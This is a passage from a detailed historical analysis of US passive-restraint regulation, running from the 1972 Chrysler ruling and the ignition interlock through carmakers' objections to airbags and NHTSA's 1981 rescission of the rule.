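The intervention moved the front-seat deadline from August 1973 to August 1975, but it probably did not delay airbags by two years, because the December 1972 court ruling would have stopped the 1973 deadline anyway. The interlock did more lasting damage. Albaum found no direct evidence that anyone in the White House suggested the interlock. Peugeot, Renault and a seat belt trade group had all raised the idea in 1970, and Ford had promoted it repeatedly in 1971. He thinks it most likely entered the rule during the negotiations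 that Nixon's order started, as a way to justify the delay.

### *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation*

Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of car importers asked the Sixth Circuit to review the rule. General Motors did not join them. The three judges decided the case on December 5, 1972, and rejected most of the carmakers' arguments.

The companies' broadest claim was that NHTSA could require only devices that were already developed and ready to install. The judges replied that Congress had passed the 1966 Act to make manufacturers develop new safety technology. A House committee had rejected an industry proposal to tie the standards to the industry's pace of innovation. Congress had also told the agency to consider whether manufacturers had the technical ability to meet a standard, which would be pointless if every standard described something they already made.

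The court limited this power. NHTSA could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business. If a deadline was near and the device still needed work, the agency should consider extending the deadline or even abandoning the project. But it could set a standard that required companies to spend more on safety research than they otherwise would.

The carmakers also argued that belts protected people better than airbags. The judges found that neither was clearly superior in every respect, since belts did better in rollovers and airbags spread the force over more of the body. The record showed that only 1 to 5 percent of people wore a lap and shoulder belt together, and the judges held that NHTSA was entitled to choose passive restraints for that reason.

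The rule failed because it specified the crash-test dummy too loosely. NHTSA had adopted a specification from the Society of Automotive Engineers that allowed the neck to be anywhere from very stiff to very flexible, which changed the forces on the head. The construction of the chest and head could vary in similar ways. Two dummies could both meet the specification and still give different readings in identical crashes, so a car might pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's.

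The Act required standards to be "objective," and two of the three judges took this to mean that repeating a test under the same conditions must give the same result. NHTSA had never claimed that its dummy gave such repeatable results. It called the dummy the best available and promised a better one. It also offered to disregard a failure in its own tests if it concluded that differences between dummies had caused it. The judges objected that this left the outcome to the agency's opinion. The engineers' own subcommittee had said that its specification could serve only as a guide.

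The Center for Auto Safety, which Nader had helped to start, warned the court against letting "the tail wag the dog" by striking down a safety rule over a testing device. The majority answered that the injury limits and test procedures were the main part of the rule and that the manufacturer's choice of hardware was secondary.

Judge William Miller dissented on this point. He thought "objective" meant only "measurable," and that NHTSA could make the industry help refine the test while developing the airbag. He warned that the majority had in effect postponed a promising device indefinitely. His approach would have kept the deadline, but carmakers would have had to design airbags without knowing exactly what the test would require.

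The court ordered NHTSA to specify a better dummy and delay the requirement until a reasonable time afterward. It also told the agency to reconsider how the rule treated convertibles and sports cars. NHTSA told Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its main focus. In April 1973 it proposed a new one, which General Motors had helped to develop. It made the choice final on August 1, less than eight months after the ruling, which fixed the legal defect.

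NHTSA could then have set a new deadline, but the people who had pushed for one had left. After the 1972 election Nixon replaced Volpe with Claude Brinegar, an oil company executive, and Toms resigned. Brinegar did not name a new head for the agency until the summer of 1973. His choice, James Gregory, came to favor passive restraints but proposed no new deadline until March 1974, after millions of Americans had encountered the seat belt interlock.

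### The ignition interlock

The *Chrysler* ruling suspended every option for cars built after August 15, 1973, except the interlock. Ford asked the same court to send that option back to NHTSA too, because it relied on the same dummy. In *Ford Motor Company v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1973), the Sixth Circuit struck out only the dummy test and kept the rest. This left the interlock, which carmakers had sought as an alternative to airbags, as the requirement. The judges pointed out that NHTSA had adopted it at the request of Ford and other manufacturers.

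With the interlock, people in the front seat had to sit down before fastening their belts. The order mattered because, according to the National Academies, people had defeated the earlier buzzers by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind them or tying a knot in it to keep it pulled out. Unbuckling during a trip set off a light and a buzzer but did not stop the engine. A driver whose engine stalled could restart it within three minutes without interference. If the system broke, a switch under the hood would override it for one trip at a time.

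When NHTSA adopted interlocks, no one had studied whether they would work. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat petitioned the agency to drop the requirement because they feared breakdowns and angry customers. NHTSA replied that these concerns were speculative and that quality control was the manufacturers' job.

The interlock did make people buckle up. In an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey, 44 percent of city drivers in interlock cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, compared with 8 percent in cars that had only the buzzer and light. But by mid-October 1973, within weeks of the new models' arrival, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock, and over 98 percent opposed it. People called it cumbersome and said it infringed their rights. Newspapers reported on drivers whose cars would not start, and owners had mechanics disconnect the system.

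In one respect this reaction supported Haddon. People who resented having to buckle up on every trip because of the interlock might have welcomed the airbag, which works without any action by the driver. Congress, however, dealt with the two devices together.

### Congress gives itself a veto

On August 12, 1974, the House was debating a bill about school buses and free repairs for defective cars. Representative Louis Wyman of New Hampshire proposed an amendment to ban the interlock. It would also have required NHTSA to let manufacturers choose belts instead of passive restraints from the 1977 model year, because Wyman did not want buyers to have to pay another $200 to $300 for airbags. Members told stories of stranded motorists. John Moss of California, the amendment's main opponent, blamed the interlock on the White House and barely defended it, but he tried to save the passive restraint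 rule. The House passed the amendment by 339 votes to 49.

Insurers and safety groups lobbied against the restriction on passive restraints. The insurer Allstate, which had bought airbag cars for its own fleet, ran newspaper advertisements about a doctor who believed that airbags had saved him and his wife. The Senate nevertheless voted 64 to 21 in September to ban interlocks and to require Congress's approval for any restraint other than belts. It then withdrew the measure because the sponsors had attached it to the wrong bill.

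The two houses of Congress compromised in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which became law on October 27. The law banned requirements for interlocks and for any buzzer that sounded for longer than eight seconds after the driver turned the key.

NHTSA kept its power to require passive restraints, but it had to follow a special procedure for any standard that did not let manufacturers choose ordinary belts. The agency had to hear oral arguments, including from any member of Congress who wanted to speak, and send the finished standard to both houses. They then had 60 days to reject it by a joint vote, without the President's signature. Once one such standard had survived, later ones would be exempt. A separate section required any manufacturer that opposed a standard as too expensive to hand over its cost figures.

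Even with the veto, a rule could take effect if a majority in either house did nothing. The veto mainly affected the officials who would have to send a rule to Congress. The D.C. Circuit (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, later wrote that the 1972 rule "foundered both in the courts and in Congress." The damage in Congress lasted longer. In Albaum's view, the reaction to the interlock continued to affect airbag regulation for the next ten years.

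Gregory's proposal of March 1974 was far more modest than Toms's. It dropped the rear seats as not worth the cost, leaving only the front seats covered, and allowed belts to provide protection in rollovers. He put off a final decision, citing the debate over the interlock, and then held a five-day public meeting in May 1975. All the carmakers now opposed the requirement. General Motors, which in 1970 had planned to have airbags in every car within about four years, said it would need another four years, and Ford said it would need 52 months. Moving the deadline back had not brought the industry any closer to meeting it, because companies had little reason to pay for the tooling when no date was in force.

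The White House had also become more skeptical of regulation. George Eads, an official at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which advised President Gerald Ford on inflation, asked NHTSA in early 1975 whether belt-use laws would be cheaper. He suggested that the government pay to put airbags in 500,000 cars a year as an experiment before requiring them. Ford Motor Company and Chrysler endorsed a large trial. Gregory said he did not oppose a trial but could not suspend rulemaking while waiting for the results.

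### Coleman's decision

William Coleman, a corporate lawyer, became Secretary of Transportation in 1975 and took over the airbag question himself. On June 9, 1976, the Department of Transportation (1976) announced a public hearing for August and proposed to extend the existing rule, which still let manufacturers choose belts, through August 1977. Nader complained in *Why the Delay in Saving Lives* that another year's delay would bring the total to eight years.

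Coleman announced his decision in December, a month after President Ford lost the election. He agreed with airbag supporters on almost every factual question. According to the D.C. Circuit, he and his successor, Brock Adams, concluded that passive restraints could prevent about 9,000 deaths and more than 100,000 injuries. They also agreed that the cost would not unreasonably burden motorists, partly because insurance premiums would fall, and that the benefits outweighed risks such as accidental inflation.

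Coleman nevertheless suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it, as it had resisted the interlock. According to Justice White's 1983 opinion, Coleman instead proposed a demonstration program in which carmakers would sell up to 500,000 cars with passive restraints to prepare the public for a later mandate. He negotiated the program with manufacturers before leaving office in January 1977.

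He had some reason for caution. A second revolt in Congress might have ended passive restraints, and General Motors had sold only about 10,000 airbag cars, too few for most people to have seen one. But the comparison with the interlock was weak, because drivers hated the interlock for interrupting them, and an airbag would stay out of sight. The program would also have been an imperfect test of public opinion, since people who choose to buy a car with airbags are less likely to object to a mandate.

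NHTSA had replaced the faulty dummy more than three years earlier, and Coleman considered the technology ready. The remaining obstacle was his prediction that the public would react badly, and a new Secretary could disagree with it. Adams concluded there was no need to wait for a demonstration and reopened the rulemaking four months after Coleman's decision.

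## Why did carmakers resist airbags, and were they right?

Carmakers objected to airbags because of their cost, their reliability, the danger to people sitting close to them, the threat of lawsuits and the lack of buyers. They also argued that seat belts did more good for less money. The evidence available by the early 1980s largely supported them on cost and on the danger to children. By then NHTSA had also accepted that no other single device protected people better than a lap-and-shoulder belt, as long as they wore it. But most Americans did not wear belts, and the carmakers had no convincing plan to change that.

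### General Motors and Ford change places

Edward Cole, the president of General Motors, said at a May 1970 conference held at the company's proving grounds in Michigan that passive restraints should be "a top priority" in reducing highway deaths. Albaum reports that Cole disliked seat belts and saw the "air cushion," GM's name for the airbag, as a way to spare people the trouble of fastening them. GM's engineers were designing airbags for every seat. Ford had started earlier but had worked only on the right front seat of a standard-size car.

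Ford grew more hostile to airbags that summer. It told regulators that belt use could rise to 60 percent in cars that had belts, and that this would do about as much good as airbags. In June 1971 it ran an advertisement in the *Washington Post* saying that airbags were at best as effective as belts that people wore. Joan Claybrook believed that Henry Ford II had turned against airbags after his company's failed public demonstration in 1969. Ford's crash tests also gave it reasons for doubt. In one, a dummy's knee blocked the bag and the dummy's head went through the windshield.

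Chrysler opposed the federal rule from the start. Volvo conceded in 1974 that airbags seemed worth their cost, given how few Americans wore seat belts, though it still preferred a law requiring people to wear them. Mercedes-Benz regarded the airbag as a supplement to a good three-point belt, which is how carmakers use it now.

GM's managers disagreed about airbags. In August 1971 a White House aide reported that the chairman, James Roche, was "very negative on the airbag" but would soon retire, and that Cole was "taking care of" his opposition. Ralph Nader later accused the next chairman, Richard Gerstenberg, of leading the company's anti-airbag faction. By the time Cole retired in 1974, he was arguing that airbags should remain optional while GM made them lighter and cheaper.

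### The first airbag cars

Ford built 831 Mercurys with passenger-side airbags in the 1972 model year, after proposing to build 2,000 to 4,000. GM followed in 1973 with 1,000 Chevrolets for high-mileage fleets. GM trusted the airbags enough to leave out seat belts, but Allstate, which bought some of the cars, added them. Smith reported in *Field testing 1000 air cushion equipped automobiles* that, in about a year of driving, the airbags inflated in nine crashes of the kind they were meant for and did not inflate in more than 230 other accidents.

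From 1974 to 1976, GM sold its Air Cushion Restraint System as an option on Cadillacs and some Buicks and Oldsmobiles. NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) describes how it worked. A detector in the bumper and a sensor in the passenger compartment together gauged the severity of a crash. Solid propellant inflated the driver's bag, and padding below the dashboard kept the driver from sliding under it. On the passenger's side, an inflator filled two bags with compressed argon, slowly in a low-speed crash and faster in a severe one.

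GM had tested its driver airbag on people. The 1974 paper *Human Volunteer and Anthropomorphic Dummy Tests of General Motors Driver Air Cushion System* covers 40 sled runs at eight severities, up to the equivalent of hitting a barrier at 30 miles an hour. The volunteers had little more than scrapes, bruises and reddened skin. The paper also compares them with dummies in 32 similar runs, in which the dummies reacted more violently.

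GM's production plans shrank as the sale date approached:

| Model year | Plan of June 1970 | Plan before June 1973 | Plan of August 1973 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 150,000 | 1,000 | | 1,000 fleet cars |
| 1974 | Capacity for 1 million | 100,000 | 50,000 | 10,243 sold in 1974–76 |
| 1975 | Every car | 1 million | 100,000 | |

Cole blamed the cuts of 1973 on NHTSA's delay in specifying its new crash-test dummy. After the agency adopted a version that met all of GM's objections, he restored half of the 1974 program and said the ruling had come too late for the rest. The delay explains the shortfall of 50,000 cars in 1974 better than the shortfall of 900,000 in 1975. Cole said mass production for 1975 would need automated tools that took at least 15 to 18 months to prepare, and GM would not order them while the federal standard remained uncertain.

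### What an airbag cost

The estimates below, from Albaum and NHTSA, give the extra cost per car. The conversions to 1982 dollars use the consumer price index and assume that each earlier estimate was in dollars of the year it was made.

| Source | Year | Cost at the time | In 1982 dollars | Production assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, front seats | 1971 | $100 | $240 | Not stated |
| NHTSA, using suppliers' figures | 1971 | About $50 | $120 | Not stated |
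| White House science office committee | 1972 | About $300 | $690 | Federal requirement |
| General Motors | 1975 | $218 | $390 | Federal requirement |
| Department of Transportation | 1977 | $112 | $180 | Federal requirement |
| General Motors | 1977 | $193 | $310 | Federal requirement |
| Ford | 1977 | $235 | $370 | Federal requirement |
| NHTSA | 1979 | About $200 | $270 | Not stated |
| NHTSA | 1984 | | $1,500 | 10,000 a year |
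| NHTSA | 1984 | | $600 | 100,000 a year |
| NHTSA | 1984 | | $340 | 300,000 a year |
| NHTSA | 1984 | | $320 | 1 million a year |

The 1984 figures show how much the cost of an airbag depended on volume. Suppose a manufacturer has fixed costs of $10 million a year. Those costs add $1,000 to each car if the manufacturer makes 10,000 airbags a year and $100 if it makes 100,000. The $900 difference accounts for the whole drop from $1,500 to $600. Tripling production to 300,000 saves only another $67 per car in fixed costs, but NHTSA's estimate falls by $260. The other $193 presumably reflects cheaper ways of making each unit, such as the automated tools GM had not bought.

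GM sold about 3,400 airbag cars a year, well below the bottom of that scale. In 1975 it told NHTSA that it had spent $60 million on the system and lost $250 on each car. The $60 million alone comes to nearly $6,000 for each airbag car sold.

Few people would buy optional airbags at a high price, but the price could not fall without large sales. In GM's survey of people who had bought full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles, 1 percent had a great deal of interest in an airbag at $300, compared with about 33 percent at $100. Allied Chemical, a supplier, said in 1975 that it did not expect to produce airbags on any meaningful scale unless a federal requirement brought large orders. A requirement would have created the sales needed to lower the price, so the cost of a few thousand optional airbags was a poor argument against requiring them.

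GM, Ford and the government were all estimating the cost of equipping the national fleet in 1977, so production volume does not explain why the carmakers disagreed with the government. The carmakers' estimates held up better, since NHTSA's 1984 estimate for full production falls between GM's and Ford's after adjusting for inflation and is nearly 80 percent above the government's 1977 figure.

GM also warned in 1975 that the added cost would cut car sales by 5 percent and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs. In a 1977 analysis, the government predicted that a price increase half as large would cut sales by 220,000 to 430,000 out of 12 million, or about 2 to 4 percent. GM's sales estimate was therefore plausible for the first year, but the government expected sales to return to normal afterward.

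### Did belts do more for less?

The carmakers' best argument was that the seat belts already in every new car worked at least as well as airbags. In 1973 GM published a study in which four of its engineers examined 706 fatal crashes and judged who would have lived with different restraints. They concluded that lap and shoulder belts would have saved 31 percent of those killed, air cushions alone 18 percent, and air cushions with lap belts 29 percent. Albaum, drawing partly on John Graham's history *Auto Safety*, says the study helped persuade GM to put lap belts in its airbag cars.

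An Allstate actuary, John Trees, pointed out that nobody had shown such judgments to be reliable. About half the cases came from a GM insurance subsidiary that covered damage to the policyholder's car but not liability, so they probably included too many single-car crashes, which tend to be more severe. These criticisms were fair, but later estimates supported the engineers' ranking. NHTSA, which had insisted in 1971 that airbags were safer than belts, estimated in 1984 that a lap-and-shoulder belt reduced the wearer's risk of death by 40 to 50 percent, compared with 20 to 40 percent for an airbag alone.

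Secretary Coleman's 1976 estimates show what followed for the country as a whole:

| Restraint in front seats | Deaths prevented a year | Value of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Belts at about the existing rate of use (20 percent) | 3,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Lap-and-shoulder belts, 70 percent use | 11,500 | $4.6 billion |
| Airbags, with 20 percent using lap belts | 12,100 | $4.5 billion |
| Lap-and-shoulder belts, everyone using them | 16,300 | $6.5 billion |

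A law that brought belt use to 70 percent would have matched the airbag with hardly any new equipment. Such laws worked elsewhere. After the Australian state of Victoria began fining people for not wearing belts, use reached 75 percent in its cities, and car occupant deaths there fell by 24 percent in nine months.

American legislatures kept rejecting laws that required seat belt use, and persuasion had little effect. In 1977 the carmakers paid for a $1.75 million advertising campaign in the Detroit area. The industry's observers reported that belt use rose from 14.7 to 21 percent, but NHTSA's observers found no change in Detroit. Even by the industry's count, the realistic alternative to the airbag in the 1970s was a belt that nearly four out of five drivers did not wear.

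Against that alternative, Coleman's figures imply that airbags would have been worth an extra $3.3 billion a year. That is $275 for each of 12 million new cars, so airbags would have paid for themselves even at Ford's 1977 price of $235. But the calculation assumes that airbags would prevent about 9,100 more deaths a year than belts were already preventing. NHTSA's 1984 estimate, which assumed slightly less lap-belt use, was 4,410 to 8,960. If benefits fell in proportion, the low end would justify spending only about $135 a car, less than GM's estimate of the cost. Whether airbags were worth the money therefore depended on how well they worked in real crashes.

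### Too few crashes to tell

By April 1976, airbags had inflated in 89 crashes on the road. Four of these crashes involved deaths, and 20 involved moderate or severe injuries. In two of the fatal crashes, the impact had destroyed the passenger compartment. In another, an unrestrained baby lying on the front seat died after hard braking. Charles Kahane, then a NHTSA statistician, calculated that four deaths were more than the agency should expect if airbags were as effective as it claimed. NHTSA did not release his analysis for several years. Kahane told Albaum that he had meant to show that the agency's estimate of airbag effectiveness was too high, not that airbags were useless.

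A year later the Department of Transportation reached a much more favorable result, estimating that airbags had cut moderate or worse injuries among people in the airbag cars by 58 percent, from an expected 91 to 38. GM, using a new panel of its engineers, claimed that airbags with lap belts worn at existing rates would save fewer lives than existing belt use alone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety said GM got this odd result because it had counted every kind of crash, including those in which no frontal airbag could help, and had ignored differences in severity.

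Smith (1977), in *Air Bag Update*, was more cautious than his employer. He wrote that GM's roughly 11,000 airbag cars had covered over 400 million miles, still too few for valid statistical conclusions. A rough calculation supports him. At the national death rate of the time, about 3.3 per 100 million miles, that much driving would involve about 13 deaths, about half of them in the front seats of cars. A device that prevented 40 percent of these front-seat deaths would lower the expected number from about six to about four, a difference that chance could easily produce.

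The carmakers were right that the field data could not prove the airbag's value, but only they could have produced more. If GM had built the 100,000 airbag cars it once planned for 1974, the country would have had a useful answer within a few years.

### False alarms and lawsuits

By April 1976, airbags had inflated by mistake six times in GM's cars. Three went off in service garages, and a fire set off another. A worn wire and a poorly made sensor caused the other two. The government estimated in 1977 that an occupant might experience one false inflation in 200 lifetimes, and it expected the rate to fall because GM had corrected the early defects. GM had also deliberately set off airbags without warning while people were driving, and no driver lost control. If cars nationwide had been fitted with airbags, some would still have inflated by mistake, but the evidence suggested that few of these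 inflations would cause a crash.

Reliability over many years was harder to judge. In the spring of 1972, one experimental airbag failed because of a badly made crimp and another because of faulty solder. Around 1980, Ford put driver's airbags in 100 Lincolns that the police in Dearborn, Michigan, used for about 18 months. Roger Maugh of Ford recalled that the sensors had corroded in every car. If he remembered correctly, Ford's hardware still had a serious problem a decade after the company had first planned to sell airbags.

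The carmakers also feared lawsuits. Legal History Blog's *Delegating to the Automobile* (2015) quotes the historian Jameson Wetmore, who describes the restraints of the 1970s as part of a new paradigm called crashworthiness, which made the car's performance in a crash a central part of safety. Under the older view, a person who died with an unbuckled belt had been careless. If an airbag failed to inflate, or inflated and broke someone's neck, the victim's family could blame the carmaker.

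GM faced five product liability suits over its airbags by April 1976. At that rate, a year's production of 10 million airbag cars would lead to about 4,500 suits, though people may sue more readily over something new. Ford agreed to join Coleman's demonstration program only if it could find liability insurance comparable to the coverage for its 1972 Mercurys.

Allstate offered to insure GM's airbag cars against such claims for no more than it would charge for cars without airbags. The company was campaigning for airbags, but it would have lost money if it had misjudged the risk. Its offer suggests that carmakers could have insured against liability, at least in the 1970s, though insurance would not have protected them from bad publicity.

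### Children close to the bag

GM took the danger to children seriously from the beginning. In 1969 it told regulators that when a dummy of a six-year-old was resting against the dashboard, an inflating bag had thrown it back with lethal force. It then paid for experiments at Wayne State University in Detroit, where researchers used baboons in place of small children, tying them close to an airbag and inflating it. Some of the tests showed that the bag could cause serious injury or death.

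GM's engineers varied the speed of inflation, used porous fabric and made the cushion unroll from the lower part of the dashboard. In May 1972 they reported good results with dummies of three-year-olds, both sitting and standing close to the bag. The two-stage inflator in the cars GM sold came from this work.

Supporters of airbags thought the danger to children was now small. In 1975 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed 4,602 children in cars leaving shopping malls in Maryland and Virginia and found 123 of them, or 2.7 percent, in positions where an airbag would hit them early in its inflation. The institute presented this as reassuring, but 2.7 percent of children riding in cars nationwide would be a great many, and the survey did not count those whom hard braking would throw forward just before a crash.

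In September 1979 GM announced it would not offer airbags in its 1980 models because new tests had again shown a risk to children near the bag. Claybrook, who by then ran NHTSA, replied that the problem was very narrow and that the airbags would save many more children than they put at risk. Less than two months later GM told her it had the problem under control, a reversal so quick that it made the warning look like an excuse.

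The warning was sound, whatever GM's motives. *Restraint Performance of the 1973-76 GM Air Cushion Restraint System* (1988) reviews crashes in which people in the original airbag cars were seriously hurt. Many were minor or moderate frontal collisions that left the passenger compartment intact, and tests on dummies and animals suggested that the victims could have been too close to the bag. Airbags later killed children who were too close when the bag inflated. Regulators in the 1970s had enough evidence to require a test with a child-size dummy near the bag, which would have been a better response than dismissing the warning.

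### Did nobody want an airbag?

GM could build 100,000 airbag cars a year but sold 10,243 in three years. GM vice president Ernest Starkman had told senators that the option would cost around $200, according to MotorBiscuit. GM was losing $250 on each one, so buyers were getting a large subsidy and still did not want it. In the survey of Oldsmobile buyers, 68 percent had been at least somewhat aware of the option, 11 percent had considered it and 3 percent had bought it.

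Opinion surveys produced whatever result their design favored. Barnes (1972), in *A Consumer Viewpoint on Car Restraint Systems*, reported that Michigan motorists strongly disliked airbags. Chrysler showed 270 couples in Kansas City a list with many disadvantages of airbags and few of belts, and only 3 percent preferred airbags. In Chicago in 1971, GM showed 630 recent car buyers films of airbags and automatic belts in action, and about half preferred airbags, even after hearing the price. GM did not publish this result. In another survey, in 1979, 70 percent of owners of large GM cars chose a $360 airbag over automatic belts costing $80 to $150, but they could not choose the ordinary belts they already had.

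GM offered airbags only on large cars, and demand for those collapsed after the 1973 oil embargo began, just as the 1974 models reached showrooms. Albert Karr of the *Wall Street Journal* met resistance from dealers when he tried to buy an airbag car in 1976. He found that many dealers knew little about airbags and often discouraged customers who asked about them. GM had made a ten-minute film to interest dealers in airbags, but few apparently saw it. When Karr asked Cole, by then retired, whether GM had tried to create a desire for the airbag, Cole answered, "No." GM's president, Elliott Estes, said on television in 1979 that the company "didn't really push" it.

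NHTSA hired the research firm National Analysts to investigate. Its 1983 report, *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System Marketing*, drew on company documents and interviews with dealers and consumers. The firm blamed uncommitted dealers and doubts among buyers that GM's market research had missed. It found no evidence that GM's management lacked commitment, and it warned that people who express interest in an airbag may not pay for one. The report is the most careful evidence on whether GM set out to make the option fail. It does not support that charge, though it is hard to reconcile with what Cole and Estes said about their own company.

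The poor sales show that few people would seek out an unfamiliar safety device and pay extra for it when the salesman advised against it. That supported Douglas Toms's decision in 1970 not to rely on optional airbags. But the sales were weak evidence that people would object to airbags that came with every car, cost less and required no buckling.

After the 1977 rule, GM promised to offer airbags on all its large cars before the deadline, and in early 1980 it expected to be able to equip 200,000 cars of the 1982 model year. But that June, with car sales falling sharply, it canceled all of its 1982 airbags to save about $20 million in investment, a third of what it had spent on the system by 1975.

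## Why was the rule rescinded, and why did the Supreme Court object?

Brock Adams's rule of 1977 was the first passive restraint requirement to survive both Congress and the courts. NHTSA withdrew it in October 1981, ten months before the first cars had to comply, because carmakers planned to meet it with automatic belts that people could unbuckle and leave off. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had not justified the withdrawal. The Court said that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags.

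### Adams's rule

Adams sent his rule to Congress on June 30, 1977. It covered only the front seats, and he applied it to large cars first because they had more room for an airbag. According to the Department of Transportation's *Motor vehicle occupant crash protection* (1977), cars with a wheelbase (the distance between the front and rear axles) of more than 114 inches had to have passive restraints from September 1981. Those over 100 inches followed in September 1982, and all other cars in September 1983.

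NHTSA forecast that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. Officials and judges also cited a figure of about 9,000. The larger figure probably includes the roughly 3,000 people whom ordinary belts were already saving.

In *Pacific Legal Foundation v. Department of Transportation* (1979), Chief Judge Wright of the D.C. Circuit described how the department estimated the number of injuries each device would prevent. Officials rated an airbag with a lap belt as preventing 66 percent of serious injuries in frontal crashes, compared with 40 percent for a lap belt alone. They multiplied each rating by the share of people they expected the device to protect and by the number of injuries that would otherwise occur. They assumed airbags would be in working order for 98 percent of people, but that only 60 percent would leave an automatic belt in use.

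The forecast therefore depended on which device carmakers chose, and Adams left the choice to them. His department thought most would have to choose airbags, because the automatic belts of the time ran from the door to the floor in the middle of the car and so suited only bucket seats. The department estimated that a quarter of American cars could use these belts, which left 75 percent for airbags. NHTSA later said it had assumed 60 percent for airbags in 1977.

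### Sued from both sides

Two groups challenged the rule for opposite reasons. The Pacific Legal Foundation and its allies argued that nobody had shown that airbags worked. Ralph Nader and his organization Public Citizen argued that the rule would take effect too late. Wright ruled against both sides, comparing them to Scylla and Charybdis, the sea monsters of Greek myth. In *Did Safer Really Have to Be Later for Big Cars?*, Nader called the judgment shallow.

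The foundation's best evidence was that five people had died in frontal crashes in airbag cars, when the department's estimates implied no more than one death. Wright thought this proved little because the figures came from only about 200 crashes, while a leading study of seat belts had used more than 15,000. Some of the fatal crashes were also probably unsurvivable with any restraint, including a head-on collision at a combined speed of over 100 miles an hour.

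The department relied mainly on experiments. Since 1969 it had run more than 2,000 crash tests at speeds of up to 50 miles an hour, 188 of them with human volunteers. Wright accepted this as enough. The *Chrysler* ruling had confirmed that regulators could require technology that was not yet in use, which they could hardly do if they had to wait for evidence from the road. In return, he expected the department to monitor how the restraints performed in real crashes and change the rule if necessary.

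Wright was less satisfied with Adams's claim that the law did not require him to consider whether people would accept passive restraints. Wright held that a standard is not "practicable" if motorists disable the equipment, as many had done with the ignition interlock. But he found that Adams had explained that he expected little resistance because passive restraints, unlike the interlock, did not require people to do anything. About 80 percent of the automatic belts in some 65,000 cars already on the road were in use. Most of these cars were presumably Volkswagen Rabbits, which also had an interlock, and NHTSA later cited the interlock as a reason to distrust the figure.

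Nader argued that Adams lacked good cause to exceed the 1966 Act's usual limit of one year. Adams had allowed four years, although NHTSA had recommended September 1980 for all cars. He had also put small cars last, even though they protected people least. Wright accepted the practical reasons for waiting. Chemical companies would have to make about ten times as much sodium azide, and small cars would need new instrument panels and possibly new engine compartments. Nader suspected that Adams had chosen a late date to avoid a veto in Congress, but Wright saw no solid evidence of this.

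Because Adams was reversing Coleman's policy, Wright also required him to give an analysis showing that he was changing it deliberately and had not simply ignored it. Adams's successors would fail to meet this requirement.

### Congress comes close to requiring airbags

Congress could have vetoed the rule under the procedure it had created in 1974, but the Senate voted 65 to 31 in October 1977 to set aside a resolution of disapproval, and a House committee kept a similar one from reaching the floor. The D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Department of Transportation* (1982) describes the later votes in detail. Congress barred the department from implementing the rule in 1979 and 1980, but this had little effect because the first deadline was in 1981.

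In 1980 House and Senate negotiators agreed on a bill that would have required General Motors, Ford, Toyota, Nissan and Volkswagen each to offer airbags on at least one line of cars in three of the four model years between September 1981 and September 1985. According to one of the bill's sponsors, GM and Ford had both said they could accept it.

The Senate approved the bill. The House voted 209 to 192 in favor, but this fell short because the bill's sponsors had used a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. They tried again on December 4, the day before the session ended, but a motion to let the House pass the bill by a simple majority failed 165 to 168. Some members objected mainly because the negotiators had written a new law that neither house had debated.

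Those three votes may have mattered a great deal, because NHTSA can withdraw its own rule but cannot repeal a statute. If the bill had passed, the new administration would have needed Congress to free the five largest carmakers from offering airbags. But the bill would not have solved the problem that ended Adams's rule, because it also required every seat belt in new cars to be detachable, starting with the 1983 model year.

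### How a passive restraint came to have a buckle

NHTSA had originally ruled out detachable automatic belts. In 1971 it proposed that people should be able to free themselves after a crash, but that the release "not cause belt separation." Its example was a lever that let the belt run out freely and then restored it. This kind of belt, later known as a continuous belt, would always be in place for the next trip.

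In April 1974 NHTSA accepted a manufacturer's suggestion that automatic belts could have an ordinary buckle, as long as an interlock and a buzzer made people fasten it again. Congress banned interlock requirements six months later. Four days after the ban became law, NHTSA deleted the interlock and buzzer but kept the buckle, although it could have returned to the 1971 design. Belts classed as passive restraints would therefore give no protection once someone unbuckled them.

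General Motors noticed the weakness and in 1978 asked NHTSA to allow a continuous belt. It argued that the agency had chosen the buckle when nobody knew much about automatic belts and no rule yet required them in every car. GM said it would now be important for as many people as possible to keep using the belts. NHTSA agreed and allowed continuous belts, but did not require them.

Carmakers then had three ways to comply, and the detachable belt was the closest to what they already made. In 1981, NHTSA estimated that the industry's plans for passive restraints, which were almost entirely for belts, would add $50 to $150 to the cost of a car. An airbag would cost $200 to $330 even if every new car had one, and up to $1,200 if a company made only 10,000 a year. After GM canceled its airbags for 1982, very few new cars would have had them.

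### The 1981 delay and rescission

When President Reagan's Secretary of Transportation, Andrew Lewis, reopened the rule in February 1981, he cited high unemployment, depressed car sales and losses at even the largest American manufacturers. He said little about how well passive restraints worked. On April 6 the White House announced a package called *Actions to Help the U.S. Auto Industry*, which included a one-year delay for large cars and a proposal to drop the whole requirement.

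Raymond Peck, the new head of NHTSA, announced the rescission on October 23, 1981, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *Rescission of the Passive Restraints Standard* (1982). In its formal explanation six days later, the agency still regarded airbags as effective but no longer expected people to get them.

| | When Adams issued the rule, 1977 | When NHTSA withdrew it, 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| New cars expected to have airbags | 60 percent | Under 1 percent |
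| New cars expected to have automatic belts | 40 percent | About 99 percent |
| People wearing ordinary belts | About 20 percent | 11 percent |
| Extra cost of automatic belts, per car | $25 | $89 on average, including fuel |
| Extra cost of an airbag, if production is high | $112 | $200 to $330 |

NHTSA's evidence about the industry's plans was weaker than the table suggests. Of the 16 manufacturers that took part in the proceeding, two said they planned to use detachable belts and three said they expected to. Five predicted that the industry as a whole would use them but did not describe their own plans, and the other six did not address the question.

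The agency's argument then depended on how many more people would wear belts. At $89 a car, passive restraints would cost about $1 billion a year. NHTSA calculated that belt use would have to rise by 13 percentage points, from 11 to 24 percent, to justify this cost. It said it could not reliably predict a rise of even 5 points, because a detachable belt, once unbuckled, was no different from the manual belts that most people did not wear.

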